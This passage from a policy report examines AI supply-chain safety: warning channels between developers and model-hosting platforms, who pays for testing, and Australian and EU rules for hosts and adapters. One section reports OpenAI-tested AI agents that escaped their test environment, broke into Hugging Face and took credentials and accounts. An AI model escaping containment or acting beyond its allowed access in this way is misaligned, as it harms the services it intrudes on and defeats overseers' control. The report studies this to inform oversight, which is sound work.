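Fine-tuning may also have weakened the flaw without removing it. If the phrase still works 10% of the time on a derivative, whoever adapted the model needs to try it about 50 times to be almost certain of seeing it work.

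Some adapters will have abandoned their accounts. If an adapter hasn't replied by the time the corrected model is ready, the platform should put a warning on the derivative's page. It should do the same for the parent model if the initial developer is a hobbyist who has lost interest.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to tell each other

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how long two capable companies can take to realise that they are investigating the same problem. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Most of the dates below come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai based partly on unnamed sources.

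| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent first tried to leave OpenAI's isolated test environment |
| 11 to 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face took place |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 18 to 19 | OpenAI's staff found signs in their logs that an agent had escaped |
| About 20 | The two companies discussed the incident |
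| 21 | OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible |

Accounts differ on when OpenAI and Hugging Face were first in contact. Satter and colleagues put it on or around 20 July, but Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected by the intrusion. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

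According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen login credentials that OpenAI had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had information that the other needed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covered what the intruder had accessed and how the company had responded, but said that the model behind the attack was unknown. OpenAI had logs that could identify it. Hugging Face most urgently needed to know, ideally within hours, whether the agents were still running and which credentials they had taken. OpenAI needed the dates of the intrusion and enough technical detail to search its own records, but neither company needed a full explanation of the cause right away.

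A warning on 9 July would have come two days before the intrusion began, but OpenAI does not seem to have known then that an agent was escaping, so a better channel between the companies could not have helped at that point. It might have shortened the four days after Hugging Face's announcement, when each company had part of the evidence. For example, a developer testing hacking agents could agree to search its logs within a day of any such announcement by a host.

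In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would continue to notify service owners directly. The owners needed to be told because they had no reason to connect odd activity on one account with a break-in at Hugging Face.

### Three existing channels

Three kinds of organisation already pass warnings between companies. None of them covers every party that handles an open-weight model.

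| Channel | Who may join | What members share | Hosting platforms and small adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that can develop or deploy leading models at scale | Weaknesses in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities | Platforms only if their owner is a member; small adapters left out |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse | AI developers, infrastructure operators and other industry partners, voluntarily | Software flaws found with AI, and fixes | Can report software flaws, but their models' behaviour is outside its purpose |
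| Child-safety hash lists | Online services and other approved organisations | Hashes of known abuse images and videos | Platforms can apply; the lists are not meant for individual adapters |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as designing tests and improving safeguards. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, which is plausible but is its own assessment.

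Hugging Face and Civitai are not among the six, and GitHub is connected only through its owner, Microsoft. So if one member tells another about a jailbreak that works on an open-weight model, the agreement gives the main platforms hosting that model's derivatives no way to learn of it. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. For flaws in open-weight models, hosting platforms would be a better place to start, because one platform can reach thousands of adapters.

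Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also set up the US testing framework, called for the clearinghouse to be created within 30 days. The Treasury leads it in consultation with defence and security agencies (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). It opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, and participation is voluntary, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The White House (2026) said that open-source software partners and infrastructure companies had helped build it.

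Gold Eagle sorts reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and passes valid reports into the disclosure system of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. This process would suit a flaw in the program that loads a model file, but not a derivative model that makes sexual images or has lost its safeguards, because there is no software to patch.

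In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts said that the government had exaggerated what the clearinghouse could do but that it might help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. When the clearinghouse launched, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was unclear how private companies would join or what rules would govern sharing.

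Child-safety organisations have shared hashes for much longer. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, which online services use to find copies. Some of these hashes still match after someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Comparing models' parameters can similarly identify altered copies, though it is not quite as simple.

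A hosting platform can use the lists to check training datasets and the sample pictures on a model's page. The lists were not designed to identify models themselves, but the same arrangement would work well for models because a file cannot be recreated from its hash. Platforms could share the hashes of models they have removed, along with the rule each one broke, without sharing the models. Each platform would then decide whether its own rules also forbid those models.

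### Trade secrets, competition law and leaks

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back information if they think it could help a competitor, a regulator or someone suing them. The worry about competitors is reasonable for an unreleased model, since rivals could learn from a report about a dangerous capability how far the company has got. This worry is much weaker for open-weight models, which rivals can download and test. A useful warning must include the model's hash, the test and the result, but it seldom needs to include anything about how the company trained the model.

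Legal risk is a more serious obstacle to sharing. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits over flaws it reported to Gold Eagle (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The Forum therefore recommends that voluntarily sharing information should not trigger a duty to report an incident. That makes sense for early warnings and near misses, but telling competitors about serious harm first should not excuse a company from reporting it.

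Competition law matters because rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products or shut out a smaller company. The US has partly dealt with this through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies some protection from antitrust claims and other liability when they share information about cyber threats, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. But the law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. A defence bill passed by the House would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Even then, the law may not help hosting platforms much, because although it might cover a jailbreak that criminals use to break into computers, it probably doesn't cover a list of deleted celebrity models.

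Keeping the group small creates its own competition problem, because six large developers get warnings that their smaller rivals do not. Admitting hosting platforms would help, but other developers may not want to describe flaws in their models to Hugging Face now that Nvidia has bought it. Hugging Face could limit such reports to a few safety staff and promise not to pass them to Nvidia's model developers, preferably with an outsider checking that it keeps the promise.

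The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose each recipient of a confidential warning has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. With six recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%. With 30 it is about 45%, and with the 449 software projects that use *distilbert-student*, a leak is practically certain.

That risk is probably worth taking for a phrase that fools a sentiment classifier. If a prompt gets a model to help with a biological weapon, however, the platform or a government tester should run the test on each derivative and tell the people who adapted it only whether it failed. They would find the fault harder to fix without seeing the prompt, but they could send each new version back for another test.

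## Who bears the cost of testing, and why parties leave it to one another

Testing a model for flaws costs money, and whoever pays for a test usually gets only part of the benefit, because the test also protects everyone else who handles the model. Each party therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### A worthwhile test that nobody buys

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, and a $5,000 test would prevent that loss 80% of the time. On average the test saves $8,000 (1% × 80% × $1,000,000), so running it gives society a net gain of $3,000.

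The developer and the hosting platform would each bear 40% of the loss, for example through lawsuits and lost customers, and the victims would bear the other 20%. The test is worth $3,200 to each company, so neither will pay $5,000 for it alone. If they split the cost, each pays $2,500 and has a net gain of $700, while the victims gain $1,600 without paying anything.

Let *p* be the chance of the loss, *L* its size, *e* the share of cases in which the test prevents it, *c* the cost of the test, and *s* the share of the loss that one party bears. The test is worth running if *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, but that party will pay for it alone only if *s* × *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*. When no party meets the second condition, none will buy a worthwhile test alone, but a group can still gain by splitting the cost if its members' shares add up to a total *S* for which *S* × *p* × *e* × *L* > *c*. In the example,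 *S* is 80% and the two companies save $6,400 between them, so any split works as long as neither pays more than $3,200.

Adding companies makes a deal harder if they only divide the same 80% into smaller pieces.

| Companies sharing the 80% | Saving for each | Cost for each if all pay | If one refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3,200 | $2,500 | The other won't pay $5,000 alone |
| 4 | $1,600 | $1,250 | The other three save only $4,800, so there is no test |
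| 8 | $800 | $625 | The other seven save $5,600 and can still pay |

With eight companies, any one of them can refuse to pay and hope to benefit anyway. If two do this, the remaining six save only $4,800, too little to justify the test. Each company would gain just $175 from the full deal, which would pay for little legal work. Adding another party helps if it bears losses that the group wasn't counting. For example, a deployer that had to compensate the victims for their 20% of the losses would add $1,600 to the savings.

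A deal can also fail because one party can hide the result. Suppose the developer runs the shared test, finds the fault, and would lose $500,000 in sales by delaying the release to fix it. The fault would cost society $1,000,000 but the developer only $400,000, so the developer loses less by keeping quiet. The platform would then have paid $2,500 for nothing, so it should insist that the tester report to both companies at once.

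Customers may not put much pressure on developers to test, because they cannot easily tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, compare a model's capabilities to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge for themselves. Customers then have to rely on published scores, which the developer may have chosen.

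### Engineers who think it is someone else's job

Even when a deal would benefit both companies, somebody has to propose it, and Widder and Nafus (2022) give some reasons why nobody might. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, they interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought preventing it was the job of someone else, almost always elsewhere in the supply chain.

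Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One engineer near the start compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the framework he used and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A lead engineer at a virtual reality company with defence clients worked much closer to the users, but was glad that programme managers dealt with them.

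Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer working on one part can ignore how the others work. This is efficient, but it lets engineers treat a harm as a problem with somebody else's part. Employers can make this worse. One engineer said his normal week included no time for thinking about responsible AI and nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

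There were exceptions. One company cancelled a customer's contract after the press reported that the customer was using the company's software unethically. On one team, an engineer disliked a project to track garment workers' movements after watching footage of their 15-hour days, and the team kept putting the project off until the client lost interest. These people acted when the company's reputation was at risk or when they could see who would be harmed. In the example, bad publicity increases the share of the loss that a company expects to bear.

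The study is small and predates ChatGPT, and it recorded engineers' views but not their employers' spending on testing. Newer papers describe a similar pattern. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls it a "nobody's fault" environment, and *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations among 20 themes in how AI escapes accountability. But Cen and colleagues still cited Widder and Nafus when they raised the problem in November 2026, so there seems to be little direct evidence of how engineers think now.

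Company behavior also fits this pattern. Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2, and CAISI then tested the model at public expense, so Z.ai got the work done for free. Z.ai may have had reasons other than cost for not publishing results.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A regulator could simply order someone to make the product safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can go wrong if the rule is weak and applies only to downstream firms. Their mathematical model has a developer and a specialist, who adapts the developer's technology for a particular use. Two numbers describe the product, one for performance and one for safety. Events happen in this order:

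1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to some level of performance and safety.
4. The specialist improves it further or walks away, in which case both earn nothing.
5. The finished product earns revenue, and the two split it as agreed.

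The simplest version leaves out performance. Revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each extra bit costs more than the last. Laufer and colleagues work through one case in which the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, and another in which it sets minimum levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product. When revenue is split evenly, their formulas give these results.

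| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.49 is below the 0.5 the product would have reached anyway, but it lets the developer stop spending on safety because the specialist now has to make up the difference. The specialist accepts this because a tiny profit is better than none.

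With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it keeps to its original plan. A minimum above 0.5 cannot make the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, every split that gives both parties a share has some weak rule that reduces safety. When they added performance back to the model and regulated only the specialist, the developer invested only in performance and left safety to the specialist.

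Regulating both parties works much better. Without a rule, each stops early because half the revenue from its extra work goes to the other. Nobody buys the test for the same reason, and a rule covering both parties works like an enforceable agreement to share the cost. In the table, safety doubles and both parties' profits rise by a third.

The backfiring result depends heavily on three assumptions. The first is that the specialist always obeys the rule, so the developer can count on it. The second is that the specialist can replace any safety the developer leaves out. This is often unrealistic, since an app maker can add a filter but can't remove abusive images from the training data. The third is that the two agree on the split before the developer does its work, so the developer can cut back on safety without losing any of its share.

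*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a similar model in which weak rules don't backfire. A provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, and they negotiate the fee after the provider has done its safety work. A less safe AI model is worth less to the firms, so the provider loses income if it cuts back on safety. This probably helps explain the different result, though Tsoy also models costs differently and includes competition. In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum that firms already meet changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces investment in safety, though a very strict one may drive companies out of the market.

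Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest too little in safety. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its own fee, so the provider doesn't get the full value of work that benefits them all. The model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

Neither model was designed mainly for open weights that anyone can download for free. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a developer that gets no share of downstream revenue has no reason to supply any safety. The specialist supplies the whole 0.5, and a minimum of 0.49 changes nothing because the developer already supplies none and can't reduce its share. The paper's proof excludes this case.

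Real developers of free models do some safety work, perhaps to protect their reputation or because they also sell a hosted version. These incentives work much like a small share of the revenue. With a 10% share, the worst weak rule would lower safety only from 0.5 to about 0.475. So backfiring is probably a minor risk for free models, and the bigger problem is that their developers gain little from making them safe. Tsoy similarly finds that total investment in safety is generally lower when firms build on open-weight models, because no provider is paying for improvements that they all share.

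There is little direct evidence of backfiring in practice, but people who design downstream tests worry about it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) offers a framework for testing finished applications and warns that it could inadvertently shift the burden away from the developers of leading models.

### Making someone liable

Liability could solve the problem in the first example by making one party bear enough of the loss. If the developer bore more than 62.5% of it, the developer would pay for the $5,000 test alone, because the test would save it more than the test cost.

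*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) recounts a 1916 case in which New York's Court of Appeals held that the carmaker Buick could not sell a car without ordinary tests of its component parts. Neither the customer nor the local dealer could see into the manufacturing process. This reasoning is hard to apply to a small firm that builds an app on an open-weight model. The firm assembles the parts, as Buick did, but often knows as little about how they were made as the dealer did.

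Companies can shift liability by contract, but Brown warns that small deployers may be too weak to negotiate good terms with large suppliers. Shifting it by law may also achieve little. In Tsoy's model, if a regulator transfers part of the existing liability from firms to their provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody invests more in safety. Adding new liability can increase investment if spending on safety would prevent most of the harm. Otherwise, it may mainly reduce profits and leave companies with less reason to invest.

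The developer of a free model can't raise a fee to cover the cost of liability, so liability would affect it more directly. It might test more or stop releasing weights.

Liability also does little to motivate testing by people who couldn't pay the damages. A hobbyist who owns $10,000 can't lose more than that, even if a court holds him responsible for the full $1,000,000, so the $5,000 test is worth only $80 to him.

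### Who pays the analyst, and who controls the work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates, which it calls very uncertain, of the cost of auditing a leading developer. A basic audit that largely takes the company's word might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that relies mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. The paper says the company under audit must not fund the more demanding audits.

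The obvious alternatives differ in who would choose the analyst and set the terms of the work.

| Source of money | Who would control the analyst | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees | The platform | It may not want bad news about popular models |
| Liability insurance | The insurer | It cares only about losses it covers |
| Public institute | The government, through budgets and appointments | Political pressure and limited money |
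| Levy on large developers | Whichever public body spends the money | Developers may lobby that body |
| Pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Control depends on who appoints the administrator |

Platform fees could pay for a lot of basic screening. Under the earlier assumptions about false alarms, reviewing every flagged model among Hugging Face's 900,000 new uploads a year would take 21 staff-years. At $150,000 per staff-year, this would cost $3.50 per upload, or about 75 cents if reviewers first spent ten minutes on each flagged model. Even a small charge could send hobbyists to another site, so it might be better to charge companies that use the platform commercially. Under either arrangement, the platform would be paying for judgments about its own catalogue.

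An insurer has a financial reason to check a model carefully, because it loses money if its analyst misses something. But an insurer that covers only the developer has the same $3,200 at stake as the developer did, so it won't buy the test either. An insurer that covers both the developer and the platform saves $6,400, so it will buy the test, but it still has no financial reason to look for harm to people who are unlikely to sue. On cyber insurance, Brown cites a US review which found that insurers did little to reduce security incidents because they lacked the data, the expertise and the ability to carry out rigorous audits at scale.

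A public institute can count the whole $8,000 benefit, including the victims' share, but its budget limits how much testing it can fund. CAISI's annual budget of $10 million would pay for at most ten of the $1 million audits, and ten would leave nothing for its own testing. Public money also doesn't guarantee independence, as the White House's reported request for informal briefings from CAISI shows.

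A levy would raise more. A charge of 0.1% on the revenue of a single company earning $10 billion would match CAISI's entire budget. Tsoy suggests a related subsidy for the provider's safety work, which the government would partly fund by taxing the companies that benefit. Compulsory payment deals with the free-rider problem directly. But a levy based on revenue would collect little from developers who give their models away, and a government can't easily collect anything from a foreign company with no local business.

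Kalkar and colleagues proposed their pooled fund because such a fund can keep the companies that pay from choosing the analyst. Without one, they write, developers largely decide what outsiders test, who does the testing and what the public sees. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access similar to employees', but disagreements have already arisen over publishing the findings. A voluntary fund would have the same weakness as the deal between eight companies, since each member could leave and hope the others kept paying.

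The best way to fund testing of widely used base models is probably a compulsory levy, paid into a fund whose administrator the companies don't appoint. Some of the money would go to testing models from companies that pay nothing, such as Z.ai. American developers might object, but Anthropic has already paid for its own tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and a fund would at least let someone other than a competitor choose the tests.

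## What the law requires of each party

A levy would need new legislation. Existing laws in Australia, the EU, the UK and the US mostly give a party a duty and leave it to fund the work itself. The laws differ a great deal in who has the duty. Australia has rules specifically for hosting platforms, the EU's AI Act focuses on model developers, and US state laws cover only the largest developers.

### Australia's rules for hosting platforms

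Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked industry bodies to write their own code for websites and apps. It rejected their draft in May 2023 because the safeguards were inadequate, according to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). eSafety then wrote binding rules itself, the *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. The standard has a category for "model distribution platforms", services that make machine learning models available and let users upload them. It applies to platforms based anywhere, as long as they serve people in Australia.

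Most of the platform's duties concern child sexual exploitation material and pro-terror material. It must:

- include a term requiring uploaders to have taken "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that their model will be used to generate either kind of material;
- enforce that term when it learns of a breach;
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access, when it learns that someone has used a hosted model to make this material, even if nobody broke the terms;
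- run systems that deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for it;
- give users a way to report problems and complain.

If eSafety takes a platform to court for failing to enforce its terms, the platform has to produce evidence of what it did, so it needs to keep a record of each case.

None of this requires the platform to test a model. The standard does require regular testing by "high impact generative AI" services, such as an image app that could produce child abuse material. But a note to the definitions excludes model distribution platforms from that category, even if visitors can run the models on the site. Hosting browser demos therefore doesn't oblige Hugging Face to test the models. The person who built a demo might have that duty, since eSafety's explanation says that an individual can be the provider of a service, but it would be hard to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist.

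Model platforms also fall outside the rule that other risky services must have enough skilled safety staff. This omission is strange, since Gorwa and Veale argue that the lack of such staff is the platforms' main problem.

### Hugging Face's changed terms

In 2025 eSafety raised concerns about whether Hugging Face was complying, saying that Australians had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of survivors of abuse. Hugging Face then changed its terms to require every account holder to take steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will be used for child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this requirement when it learns of a breach from a user's report or its own safety work.

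If a platform doesn't comply, eSafety can ask a court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. According to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the maximum for an individual is 30,000 penalty units of A$330 each, or A$9.9 million, and a corporation can face five times that. The maximum applies to each contravention, but eSafety says it generally pursues systemic failures, so a platform is unlikely to face a penalty for missing one model.

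The new terms make uploaders responsible for considering misuse before anyone else can download the model. This makes sense for an honest uploader who has adapted a model, since they know which pictures they trained it on and can easily check them. It does nothing to stop an uploader who wants the model to make abuse images.

In many countries even honest uploaders can't legally test whether a model will produce abuse images by asking it for them, so they have to rely on indirect steps, such as screening the training data. The standard doesn't list any steps, and what counts as appropriate depends on factors such as the severity of the risk and the reach of the service. When a complaint arrives, the platform has to judge whether the uploader did enough, which uses some of the analytic capacity that the rule seemed to save. Requiring uploaders to describe their precautions in the model card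 would make that judgment easier.

Later findings suggest that the change in terms had a limited effect. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) covered that summer's AI Forensics study, in which most of the leading image tools undressed an adult woman in a test picture on a plain request. Tools that do this so readily may have little to stop them doing the same to a child, and some of the requests that reached the researchers' decoys targeted minors. Many uploaders had probably taken no useful steps, or none that remained in the finished app. The study doesn't prove that anyone broke the new terms, however, because they concern children and terrorism.

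eSafety got a quicker result from a British company that ran three popular "nudify" services, which together received about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. The regulator formally warned the company in September 2025, and the company withdrew the services from Australia. The only visible result with Hugging Face so far is a new clause. eSafety can require compliance reports from model platforms, and a count of the models removed under the clause would be much better evidence of whether it works.

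### What the AI Act requires of developers

The EU's AI Act defines a model's "provider" as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines clarify that when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer is still the provider, not the repository.

The main duties apply to general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The guidelines' rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Many older image generators probably fall below that compute threshold. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Articles 53 and 55 set out these duties as follows.

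| Provider's duty | General-purpose model | The same, if open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes, even if open-source |
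| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes, even if open-source |

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the core of these duties or their dates, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

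The information owed to downstream firms must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. The Act's Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the licence, the acceptable uses, the types of input and output, and where the training data came from. It doesn't list test results. The regulator can request them, but a firm choosing between two models can't demand them under this rule.

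The exemption for open-source models removes even that minimum. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's parameters and basic information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. A licence restricted to research or non-commercial use doesn't count. The reasoning is that people can examine an open model for themselves. CAISI or a security firm can do this, but a small company that builds a photo app usually lacks the skill to learn much from the weights, even though it can download them. Unless the model has systemic risk, the law entitles the company to nothing more from the developer.

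A firm that builds a product on a model may have its own duties. If it turns a general model into a tool for screening job applicants, for example, it becomes the provider of a "high-risk" system and has to assess and document the whole product. An employer that uses the tool (a "deployer" under the Act) has to follow the instructions and monitor how the tool performs. These would be the Act's most useful rules for finding faults between components, but the Omnibus has postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

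### When an adapter becomes a provider

An adapter who changes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. An adapter who can't find out the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document the training data used for the modification but not the data used to train the original model.

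Hobbyists will almost never reach this threshold. A good graphics card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it would have to run continuously for more than ten years to reach a third of 10²³. Fine-tuning an image model on a particular face takes a few hours.

People can apply the test before they start work, but it measures effort, which indicates very little about risk. Weakening GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic a minute fraction of what it costs to train such a model, and merging two models or compressing one takes hardly any training. The adapters who most need to rerun safety tests can therefore have no duty under this part of the Act. A better test might be whether the adapter removed safeguards or added a dangerous skill, though the adapter would need to test the model to find out.

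### Complaints from downstream firms and alerts from scientists

The Act gives two groups outside the developer a formal way to bring problems to the AI Office. One is downstream providers, which can complain under Article 89 that the developer of a general-purpose model has broken the rules. The provider must describe the facts, identify the provisions involved, and explain why it thinks the developer has breached them.

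The definition of a downstream provider may not cover every firm that integrates an open-weight model. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it covers a firm that integrates its own model or one supplied by another company "based on contractual relations". A firm that pays for access clearly has a contract, but one that downloads an open-weight model has only a licence, and countries differ on whether that is a contract. If the open-source relief applies, the complaint would often be pointless even if the firm were covered, because the developer owes it no information.

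Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable EU-wide risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can demand information and, if necessary, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

This route suits a finding like CAISI's on GLM-5.3, which concerned a widely available model with unusual hacking ability. It doesn't suit a derivative made to humiliate one woman, because the risk is not on that scale. The Omnibus also simplified the fees national governments pay to consult the panel's experts, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which might matter to a small regulator with no testers of its own.

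### Whether the nudification ban reaches hosts

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

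Nobody may place such a system on the EU market or put it into service if its purpose is to make this material. The ban also covers a system with a more general purpose if it lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification. Open-source systems are not exempt. Most of the image tools that AI Forensics tested would seem to fall under this ban, since they undressed someone on a plain request.

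The ban probably doesn't directly cover a platform that only stores other people's tools. Placing a system on the market means being the first to supply it there in the course of a commercial activity. If a start-up publishes an undressing app as a Space on Hugging Face, the start-up is the one placing it on the market. Hugging Face would at most be a distributor under the Act, and the ban has no separate rule for distributors.

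The answer is less clear if the uploader is a hobbyist with no commercial purpose. A regulator could argue that the platform, as a business, is then the first commercial supplier. The wording allows that argument, but it fits badly with Article 2, which leaves the existing liability rules for hosts unchanged. But a platform that runs an image generator under its own name is the provider of that system, so the ban applies to it as it would to anyone else.

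Another gap is that the ban covers AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A Space has an interface, but a LoRA file that lets an image generator reproduce a particular woman's face has none and does nothing until someone combines it with other software. Fine-tuning might also count as a significant technical modification, which would help the developer of the original generator. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so it could still clarify some of these points.

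The man in the earlier example, who tuned a generator on photographs of a woman he knew, might escape the ban altogether, which would leave his case to criminal law. He supplied a model file rather than a system, and he didn't do so as a business. The rule on using these systems applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity.

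The Digital Services Act closes part of the gap. Its definition of illegal content includes information about illegal products and services, so it should cover a page offering a banned undressing app. A host that ignored a precise notice about the page could then lose its protection from liability, so the ban affects hosts indirectly. The ban also gives people who report an undressing Space a clear rule to cite in the evidence pack, which has a field for it. This helps much less with a bare model file, which the ban may not cover.

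But the Digital Services Act doesn't make most hosts look for these tools. It forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, and only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce wider risks and pay for an audit. Hugging Face reported 18 million users worldwide in September, though that figure isn't directly comparable because visitors without accounts can also count toward the threshold. Hugging Face is not among the platforms the Commission has been pursuing over the ban. On the ban's first day, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

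The Omnibus connects the AI Act to the Digital Services Act for very large platforms, but not for medium-sized hosts below that threshold. If an AI system is part of a very large platform, the Commission can enforce the AI Act against it and will start from the risk assessment that the platform already has to make. Hugging Face distributes more models than anyone else, yet it can be too passive to count as a provider under the AI Act and too small for the strongest duties in the Digital Services Act.

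Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, describe the same weakness in the EU's rules on sexual deepfakes generally. The strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and counted 50 as affected, 46 of them women. The count is broad, since only eight had manipulated images online at the time. All eight were women, and none could rely on a fixed deadline for removal. They want hosts, app stores and payment companies to have their own duties, and the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

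Enforcement has started slowly. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their regulators, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. One day is too early to judge the ban, but the missing regulators matter more because the AI Office's exclusive powers mostly cover systems built by the same group of companies as the underlying model, or systems inside very large platforms. A national authority would oversee a Space that a hobbyist built on somebody else's model.

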